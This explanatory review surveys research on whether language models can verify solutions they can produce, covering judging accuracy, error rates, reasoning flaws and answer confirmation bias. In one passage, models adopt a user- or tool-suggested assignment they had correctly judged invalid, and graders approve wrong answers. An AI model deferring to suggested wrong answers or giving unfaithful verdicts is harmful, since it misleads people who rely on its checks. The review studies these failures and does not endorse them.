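# Can language models check the solutions they can produce? Self-verification and consistency under rephrasing

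## Solving, judging and answering consistently: what is being compared

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a piece of writing one small chunk at a time. People use these models to solve problems and, increasingly, to check solutions. In self-verification, one model acts first as the generator, which produces a solution, and then as the verifier, which judges whether that solution is correct. Paraphrase consistency is the separate requirement that the model give the same answer to questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

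*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the sum 4 × 28 + 15 with the right answer, 127, and a wrong one, 137. An experimenter can test a model on this sum in three ways. The first is to ask for the answer. The second is to show the model a worked solution, ending in 127 or in 137, and ask whether it is correct. The third is to reword the question, for example by asking how many pencils Ana has if she starts with 15 and buys four boxes of 28. Most people who can do the sum can do all three tasks. For a language model, each request is a separate prompt with a separate chance of error. Nothing in the way a model works guarantees that one which answers 127 will also reject 137, or will answer 127 again when the sum is about pencils.

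The two questions are whether a model that can solve a problem can also judge solutions to it, and whether its correct answers stay correct when the problem is reworded. Computer science offers a credible argument that judging should be easier than solving. Testing that argument first requires some background on how models produce answers and how to tell when a verdict is wrong.

### How a model arrives at an answer

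A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable ones.

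Suppose a model answers 127 in 85% of its runs, 137 in 10%, and other numbers in the rest. Two runs of the same question will then disagree more than a quarter of the time. So if the model answers 127 to the sum and 137 to the pencil question, that does not yet show that it is sensitive to wording. The experimenter first has to repeat the original question and measure how often the answer changes without any rewording.

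Some of this variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see. According to a summary with the same title on OpenAI's forum, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After a fix that made the results independent of batch size, the completions were all identical.

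In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities by running exam questions through four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters at different batch sizes. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The finding applies directly to judging, because a verdict is often a single word. A verifier may well reverse its verdict on an identical request if it gives the word "correct" a probability of 0.51, but almost certainly will not if the probability is 0.99.

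How much variation between runs affects a test score seems to depend on the test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same set of tasks shifted by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same work. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of 43 items produced the same number of valid results in every run. A steady average can therefore hide changes in individual answers, which are what self-verification and paraphrase consistency are about.

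A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the standard training method, in which the model samples several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference solution, and the model is rewarded for a match. The paper also describes a different exercise, in which the model sees a problem with a finished solution and is rewarded for correctly judging that solution. A model can therefore be trained extensively in solving and hardly at all in judging. Longer chains of reasoning contain more tokens at which a small rounding difference can make two runs diverge.

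### Oracles

Experimenters need a source of correct verdicts, called an oracle, to tell when a verifier has judged wrongly. Researchers use rather different things as oracles.

An answer key is enough to grade the sum. The key lists 127, and a program marks any solution that ends in 127 as right, without checking the working. A solution that miscalculates 4 × 28 as 102 and then adds 25 to get 127 is also marked right.

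Some problems need no answer key because a program can test the solution against the rules. A finished Sudoku grid, for example, is right if every row, column and box contains each number once. Such a program is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts a wrong solution. Running code against a set of tests is a weaker check, since the code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't include.

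A proof checker applies the same idea to mathematics. It takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. On 24 November 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported an example in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's proof that two classes of algebraic computation differ. Lean, a widely used checker, verified the formal proof, which runs to 73,000 lines. Lean checks every inference but not whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 noted in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). If someone drops an assumption or alters a definition while translating the statement, Lean will still certify a proof of something else, and only a human reader can catch that.

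For a proof in ordinary prose, or a research proposal, the oracle is usually an expert grader. Studies treat the grader's judgment as correct by convention, but experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, so some of the errors attributed to a model will be the grader's.

Some studies also use a strong model in place of the oracle. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had small Qwen3 models pick the best of their own short stories and treated GPT-5.2's preferences as ground truth. There may be no better option for fiction at that scale, but such a result measures how far two verifiers agree, not how often the small models are right.

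### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right solutions that it rejects. (Papers disagree about which of these errors is the "false positive", because some of them count finding a mistake as the positive result.)

Plain accuracy mixes the two errors together, and the mixture can mislead badly. Take 100 solutions from a good solver, 90 of them right and 10 wrong:

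| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Checks, with some errors | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 20% | 10% | 85% |

The verifier that accepts everything has the highest accuracy in the table and is useless. Balanced accuracy exposes it. This measure is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, which comes to

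balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2.

Any verifier that gives the same verdict every time scores one half, as Kawada and Kellis point out for one that always answers "invalid".

How far to trust an accepted solution depends on the solver's accuracy as well as the verifier's error rates. If the verifier in the bottom row checks 100 solutions to hard problems and only 10 are right, it accepts 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Two thirds of the solutions it accepts are then wrong, compared with 2 in 83 on the easy set, even though its error rates are the same. A verifier that looks dependable on problems its generator mostly gets right can therefore be nearly useless on the harder problems where people most want one.

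### Why checking looks easier than solving

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. Checking a proposed list of 300 names, however, takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. The same gap between finding and checking appears in large Sudoku grids and in colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A map of 50 countries has about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings, but checking one of them means inspecting at most 144 pairs of neighbours.

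These problems belong to a class called NP. In the official description that Stephen Cook wrote for *The Millennium Prize Problems*, edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, a yes-or-no question about an input *w* is in NP if there are a quick test *R* and a fixed number *k* such that

the answer is yes exactly when some *y* exists with |*y*| ≤ |*w*|ᵏ for which *R*(*w*, *y*) holds.

The bars stand for length, and *y* is the certificate, such as the list of 300 names or the coloured map. "Quick" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer quickly without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question in December 2026, and the proof that VP and VNP differ does not settle it. Most complexity theorists expect that P and NP differ. If they do, some problems have solutions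 that are quick to check but that no algorithm can find quickly.

Language model researchers have borrowed this argument and added to it. Motwani and colleagues cite P versus NP and add, from learning theory, that a verifier is a simpler kind of function than a generator and so should need fewer examples to learn. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a deduction problem to a route from premises to conclusion. The generator has to find the whole route, while the verifier only has to check each step of a route it is given. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. It adds that a verdict is one choice between "true" and "false", whereas a written answer is a long series of choices, each of which makes the task harder.

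The remark about short verdicts is the weakest of these, because a one-word verdict can take as much work to reach as a page of text. Random guessing also scores 50% on average on yes-or-no questions, so scores of 60% at solving and 65% at judging don't show that judging is easier for a model.

### Where the argument runs out

If P and NP differ, some problems are easier to check than to solve, but not necessarily most. How easy verification is depends on the task and the check. The sum 4 × 28 + 15 is not usefully easier to check than to solve, because the only full check is to do it again. Checking the last digit is quicker but only partial. Since 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 makes 7, the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137, although both are wrong. Kawada and Kellis list the quick checks available for each kind of problem they study, along with the errors each check misses.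 Putting proposed values back into a suitable system of linear equations exposes every wrong solution. For a word problem, the quick check is whether the number is of a sensible size, which misses every wrong number within the sensible range.

How hard an answer is to check can also depend on whether it comes with a certificate, which is extra information that helps prove it correct. Multiplying two enormous primes is easy, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking such a number is therefore harder than producing it, unless the factors are supplied too.

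When a problem has a single right answer, a verifier can always solve it again and compare answers, which gives a baseline that is easy to compute. If the imaginary model that reaches 127 in 85% of runs and 137 in 10% verified by re-solving, it would reject 127, the right answer, in 15% of cases and accept 137 in 10%, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5% on that pair. If it does much worse than this, the cause is something other than difficulty with the sum. Re-solving is also most likely to accept the wrong answers that the model itself produces most often. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a bias in this direction in real models, which often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Re-solving doesn't help with a proof, a program or an essay, because two correct attempts may have little in common.

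The argument does not cover claims about all cases. A valid three-colouring is a short certificate that a map has one, but nobody knows a general kind of short certificate that a map has none. Claims like this belong to a class called coNP, whose standard example is the set of tautologies, logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. Cook explains in Carlson and colleagues that the conjecture NP ≠ coNP is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. Similarly, one malicious input proves that a program has a security hole, and anybody can run it to check. The claim that the program has no hole covers every possible input, and a reviewer who has found nothing may not have found the hole yet.

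A written proof is easier to check because its steps form a finite list, but long proofs are still hard to check reliably. A verifier must pass all the sound steps and still catch the one bad step, wherever it is. If it mistakes one sound step in a hundred for an error, independently each time, it will reject about 87% of correct 200-step solutions. Making it more lenient reduces these rejections but makes it more likely to miss a real error. Complexity theory treats 200 steps as a small number and assumes that the checker never misreads one.

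The main difficulty with applying P and NP to language models is that these classes describe how much computation the best possible procedure needs as problems grow, while a trained model does whatever its training has made likely. If, as some researchers hold, models often retrieve solutions instead of reasoning their way to them, then the computation needed to solve a problem from scratch is not the relevant measure.

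Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt solutions they correctly reject when asked only to judge them, even when checking is easy. One of their tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of propositional clauses, the kind of problem Cook used to found the theory of NP-completeness. Going through the clauses one by one takes little computation and fully checks a proposed assignment. They tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. In one trial, a model only had to judge a proposed assignment. In another, it had to solve the problem after a user or a software tool had suggested the same assignment. When models had correctly rejected an assignment in the judging trial, they adopted it as their answer in the solving trial in 93 to 100% of cases. One model rejected every invalid assignment when judging but gave all of them as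 its own solutions when solving.

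## Judging answers to questions the model can answer itself

The models that Kawada and Kellis tested could reject a bad solution but then used it anyway. Other researchers have looked for a different failure, in which a model answers a question correctly but misgrades someone else's answer to it. They measure the production-evaluation gap, which is a model's accuracy at solving a set of problems minus its accuracy at judging solutions to them. A model that solves 88% of the problems and judges 80% of the solutions correctly has a gap of 8 points. The gap is easy to misread because the judging score depends heavily on whose answers the model judges.

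West, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the claim in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposing that models learn to reproduce expert-looking output without the understanding a person would need first. On 13 language datasets, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a response, which crowdworkers marked, and also pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing and lost to them at picking. How well the models picked depended heavily on the wrong options. In one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The team also questioned models about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

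This experiment compares models with people, not a model's judging with its own solving. A model could pick the correct answer more often than it writes one and still fit the paradox, as long as people pick better than it does. The writing and picking scores also aren't on the same scale, because any acceptable response counts as correct on the writing task, but only one option does on the picking task.

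### Grading trivia without a key

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared a model's accuracy at answering questions with its accuracy at grading answers to them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13b, a small open model, 905 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with known answers. Three of the researchers marked every answer against the answer key. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then each graded the other models' answers without the key. Each grader first wrote its own marking scheme for four verdicts ("correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know"), then gave only a verdict for each answer. If the verdict was "partially correct", a second prompt asked the grader to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". The grading accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" verdicts and any that stayed "partially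 correct".

The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. The final column is the score a grader would get by accepting every answer, and it is approximate because some verdicts were left out.

| Grader | Accuracy at answering | Accuracy at grading | Grading, without Vicuna's answers | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 77.5% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 87.5% | 64% |
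| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 79% | 71% |

GPT-4 was 8 points less accurate at grading answers than at answering the questions itself, and GPT-3.5 was 17 points less accurate, while PaLM-2 graded slightly better than it answered. Vicuna's answers account for nearly all of the shortfall. Vicuna got only 46% of the questions right, and it often added new questions to its answers. Graders labelled those answers inconsistently. Without Vicuna's answers, GPT-4 graded about as well as it answered.

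The last column is more damaging than the gap. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 graded no better than a rule that accepts everything, so only GPT-4's verdicts added much. *The Future of Facts* builds this correction into its measure of a verifier. If α is the share of wrong candidates, then

usefulness = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α),

where the subtracted term is the score of the better constant verdict. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of GPT-4's answers, of which 88% were correct, so its usefulness there was −10 points. GPT-4 scored +21 on PaLM-2's answers.

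The drop on Vicuna's answers also doesn't prove that bad answers are harder to judge, because a grader that approves most answers will score well on a strong model's answers and poorly on a weak one's. *Variation in Verification*, a 2026 conference paper that tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks, found that weak generators' errors are easier to detect. Unlike Oh and colleagues' graders, its verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

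Oh and colleagues then kept only the questions that the grader itself had answered correctly, where they expected perfect grading. They put the accuracy at 80 to 90%. Their pooled counts come out a little lower, and they split very unevenly between the two kinds of error:

| Grader | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 68% | 14% | 59% |
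| GPT-4 | 79% | 20% | 21% | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | 78% | 84% | 9% | 53% |

PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer, so its verdicts were barely better than chance. GPT-3.5 accepted wrong answers at about five times the rate at which it rejected right ones. Oh and colleagues describe its errors as balanced, and the counts were similar (221 false acceptances and 228 false rejections), but it graded about five times as many right answers as wrong ones. The models also failed to mark some of their own correct answers as correct. This happened with 7.7% of them for GPT-4, about 4% for PaLM-2 and 18% for GPT-3.5, which gave many of these answers a verdict of "I don't know".

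Graders also often approved another model's right answer to a question they had missed. GPT-3.5 did so 73% of the time, GPT-4 78% and PaLM-2 89%. Oh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful grading, since the verdict contradicts the grader's own answer. PaLM-2 was probably just inclined to approve answers, because it accepted wrong ones nearly as often. GPT-4 may well have recognised some answers it had failed to recall, although its rate is based on only 45 cases.

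Both results partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. If they keep only questions the grader solved, its solving score is 100% and its judging score can't be higher, while if they keep only questions it missed, its solving score is zero and its judging score can't be lower. Both patterns would also appear if a model took the same quiz twice with different wording and the questions were selected by its first-round answers. Errors in judging solved questions are therefore weak evidence of anything specific to judging. The 84% false acceptance rate is much stronger evidence.

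### Does solving a question help in judging it?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined question by question whether models judge answers better when they can solve the problem themselves. Eleven judge models reasoned step by step before grading each answer from three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. Knowing the answer appeared to help a lot. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the judges scored 86 to 91 when grading answers to questions they had solved and 33 to 55 on questions they had missed.

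Those are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. F1 rises with the proportion of right answers among those being judged. A judge that accepts everything scores 95 when 90% of the answers are right and 46 when 30% are. The questions a judge can solve tend to be easier, so the weaker models also get them right more often. A similar gap in scores would therefore appear even if being able to solve a question did not help the judge assess answers to it.

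To remove the effect, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge solved it (*G*), whether its verdict was right (*J*) and whether the answer under review was right (*A*). They then computed the correlation between *G* and *J* with the linear influence of *A* taken out:

*r*(*G*, *J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*, *J*) − *r*(*G*, *A*) · *r*(*J*, *A*)] / √([1 − *r*(*G*, *A*)²] · [1 − *r*(*J*, *A*)²]).

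A value of 0 means no remaining link and 1 a perfect one. For eleven judges on three datasets, 25 of the 33 values fell below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, which seems too strong. The best judges missed so few of the school-level maths problems that there was little variation left to correlate. All eleven judges were also too lenient, marking 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than were correct, and a lenient judge will accept most correct answers whether or not it can produce them itself. Across models, the better solvers were still the better judges, and *Variation in Verification* reports the same general pattern, though its strength varies with difficulty. A strong solver is therefore a reasonable choice of judge, but whether it solved a particular question is a weak guide to whether its verdict on that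 question is right.

The link became much stronger when Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values exceeded 0.5. Some of this increase is automatic, since a judge that compares answers with its own will be right mostly where its own answer is right. Still, it suggests that judges often had the relevant answer available and did not use it unprompted. The method can make verdicts worse when the judge's own answer is wrong. On MMLU Pro, it improved verdicts only for models that could solve more than half the questions.

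### Models that contradict their own examples

Each of these tests needs an oracle, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that doesn't. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it passes the questions we use to test whether people understand it, yet fails elsewhere in ways that no person who passed would. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that broke it, and then recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

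In the incoherence test, the model first writes an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept such as slant rhyme. Then, in a separate query, the model judges whether what it wrote is a slant rhyme. The score is twice the share of cases in which this judgment contradicts the original request, so 0 means complete coherence and 1 means the model does no better than chance. Other researchers study a closely related property called generator-validator consistency.

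Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and report scores from 0.02 to 0.64, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means they contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.04 and 0.03. Reasoning may not explain these low scores, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.09, better than the reasoning model o1-mini at 0.16.

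A contradiction does not show which step went wrong. A model that writes a bad rhyme counts as incoherent if it rightly rejects the rhyme and coherent if it approves it, so a consistently mistaken model can get a low score. In a second test, models wrote new questions related to a benchmark question they had answered correctly, produced both an answer and a slightly wrong answer to each, and graded these in fresh prompts. On the same doubled scale, o3-mini's score rose from 0.03 to 0.66. The slightly wrong answers may explain much of that increase, though the subject matter also changed.

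When models had defined a concept correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues also had them classify other people's examples and write their own. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples and got 40% of their own wrong. The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for writing, because only the classification rate is doubled to account for lucky guesses. The models therefore made fewer errors judging examples than producing them, but their failure rate for judging was higher after that adjustment.

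### Which errors judges make

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that models from several families were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the problems themselves. This was true in multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems, so the production-evaluation gap is not limited to trivia.

Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues' eleven judges showed the same pattern, as did two of Oh and colleagues' three graders. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports it in three languages. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) reports an exception. Without extra training, open models rejected 75.6 to 85.3% of valid solutions to linear equations written in an unusual form. Judges may respond to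 how closely a solution resembles a typical correct one, which would explain why they accept fluent wrong answers but reject correct answers that look unusual.

Models also missed small, local errors in solutions that were nearly right, much as GPT-4 had with the subtly wrong summaries. A judge's measured accuracy will thus depend on how the experimenter made the wrong answers. (Most of these tests mark only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.)

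Finally, verification improved when the prompt contained a rubric, a list of requirements for a correct solution. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test built on professional financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between a model's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, though the model still marked more generously than the experts. A rubric doesn't help if the judge lacks the facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 test pairs was 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats it.

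### Recognising a fact before producing it

*The Future of Facts*, by contrast, distinguishes three kinds of case in which a model may check answers better than it produces them. In factual cases, such as confirming a capital city rather than naming it, correctness is objective and the ability comes from identifiable sentences in the training data. In computational cases, such as a hard puzzle, correctness is still objective, but the skill draws on examples scattered throughout the data. In aesthetic cases, such as preferring a better writer's prose without being able to match it, correctness is not objective and the ability can't be traced to particular training data. The paper's experiments test only factual cases.

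Nobody can tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrased statements of each fact, but never on questions. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. They scored the last two tasks together by balanced accuracy.

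As the models learned the facts, every one of them improved at verifying answers before it improved at producing them. For a time, a model could judge answers well above chance while naming almost none of the cures. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept some of it throughout. The gap was not visible in the training loss, a measure of prediction error, which fell steadily.

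The researchers next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in larger models and those that had trained longer on the old facts.

The last phase replaced the cure in every statement with a different one. The models gave the new cure when asked for an answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new cure and the old one. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new statements did not mark the old cure as wrong, so the models had no direct reason to start rejecting it.

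A rougher test of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 used stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which people write about to very different degrees. For the least-covered facts, the models could neither produce nor verify answers. With more coverage they could verify answers but not produce them, and with still more they could do both. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, its verification accuracy is 68%, still clearly higher than the 50% it achieved when producing scores.

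If two friends disagree about the score of such a game and one of them is right, they could ask GPT 5.4 about each score separately. The model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent, which they may not be.

The multi-verse pattern appeared in weekly music charts. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not help overall. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, while it reduced Gemini 3's bias towards accepting statements.

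*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case of recognition without recall. For 7.2% of questions on average, a model ranked a correct answer above every incorrect candidate, even though it had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The ranking came from the model's internal signals rather than a written judgment, so the model might also have failed to express this knowledge if asked to judge the answers.

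### How both findings can hold

The two bodies of work mostly cover different questions. Models are better at recognising an answer than producing it when they have only half learned the fact, and *The Future of Facts* includes many facts of that kind. GPT-4 could already answer 88% of Oh and colleagues' trivia questions, so recognition could add little, but a bias towards approving answers or against odd phrasing could still make its verdicts wrong. The updating phase shows that one training history can produce both results. Before the update, models could recognise cures that they could not yet name. Afterwards, they named the right cure but still approved the wrong one, which is a production-evaluation gap.

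The difficulty of verifying also depends on which wrong answer the model is shown. *The Future of Facts* notes that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a model's advantage at verifying over answering can shrink or vanish as the wrong candidates become more plausible. Memory helps less outside factual questions. For example, a model can't recognise the output of a program it has never seen, so it has to trace the steps, and a mistake in tracing does as much harm as a mistake in solving.

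This makes it slightly surprising that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found mathematics and logic especially suited to improvement through verification. It can happen because a judge can be less accurate than the solver and still be useful. Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100, then judges its answers, accepting 25% of the wrong ones and rejecting 25% of the right ones. Its judging accuracy is 75%, five points below its solving accuracy. But if it discards every answer it rejects, 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain, so 92% of the remaining answers are right. This calculation assumes that the model catches 75% of its own mistakes. The paper also found that models from a different family were more effective verifiers than the solver itself.

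## Judging the reasoning when the final answer is right

A teacher marking homework checks the working as well as the answer, but a model can do well on most of the tests described so far by just re-solving the problem and comparing answers. It would then accept a solution that reaches the correct answer, 127, through two mistakes that cancel out.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which is harder still. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

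Some models, called process reward models, are trained to score each step of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested eleven of them on ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The two that the paper introduced located the faulty step in 54% and 58% of cases, averaged over four problem sets. The other nine located it in 4% to 38%. Four of the models often gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, so they may have been scoring the answer more than the reasoning.

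### A dataset of right answers with flawed working

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset to separate judging the reasoning from finding the answer. Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) contains 1,001 solutions that end in the right answer but have one of four flaws:

- Missing premises (258 solutions): the researchers deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question doesn't give.
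- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in random order, so that some steps use results the solution hasn't reached yet.
- Missing reasoning (228): they removed an essential step.
- Circular reasoning (256): they had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the right answer in academic language without deriving it.

Two control sets contain 861 solutions each. One pairs sound reasoning with right answers and the other pairs flawed reasoning with wrong answers, so a grader that only compares answers will do well on both.

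After seeing six marked examples, graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. A mark counted as right if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less. The nine models were DeepSeek R1; OpenAI's o1, GPT 5, GPT 5.4 and GPT 6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5; and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also gave a smaller version of the test to 195 people.

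| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5 to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4 to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2 to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the flawed solutions with right answers, o1 scored 25.2%, GPT 5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Fable 5 83.4%. Fable 5, the best of the nine models, therefore still accepted 16.6% of these solutions. The models caught most circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps.

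At least one of these scores changed between versions of the paper. Sun and colleagues put GPT 5.4 at 47.9% in the first version, from May 2026, but in the current version its score is between those of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the wrong-answer solutions, so graders might have been reacting to its style. The researchers had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and five models still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them. Opus 4.7 scored lowest, missing 11% compared with 2.6% before, so style had probably helped it a little. The wrong-answer solutions still contain different types of error, such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, which may be easier to spot than an omitted step whatever the final answer is.

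### How people compare

Each of the 195 participants, all US adults, solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same rubric and examples as the models. Nobody saw the same underlying problem twice. People were 6.3 points worse at catching flawed solutions than at solving problems, while GPT 5 was at least 43 points worse.

The size of this gap depends on how well the grader solves problems. Fable 5's gap is at least 11 points, wider than the human one, although the model beat people at both tasks. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the results for sound and flawed solutions with right answers, is 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT 5, and about 87% or more for Fable 5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they graded only grade-school problems, while the models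 also graded competition problems, which were harder for them to grade.

People spent less time grading than solving, but the models wrote more tokens when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems, so their grading mistakes don't seem to come from checking too quickly.

### What the graders wrote

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an answer confirmation bias, in which a right answer makes a model more inclined to judge the reasoning valid. Their first evidence comes from the reasoning that models wrote before giving a mark. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled each text by whether the grader had solved the problem independently or traced the solution's steps. It also labelled whether the grader had missed the flaw, noticed something odd but explained it away, or penalised the flaw.

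On VAIR solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves and then missed the flaw or explained it away. They almost never explained flaws away when the final answer was wrong. They also solved the problem themselves less often when both the reasoning and the answer were right than they did on VAIR solutions. This counts slightly against the idea that models solve the problem and compare answers by habit, since the answers match in both cases. Something about the flawed solutions may have prompted graders to solve the problem themselves.

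The labels are only moderately reliable. On 100 texts that the researchers labelled by hand, the annotator model matched their first label 73% of the time and their second 75% of the time. Always choosing the most common option would have matched 62% and 65%. The instructions also defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the label partly includes the failure it is supposed to explain. For the closed models, the annotator model saw only a summary of the reasoning.

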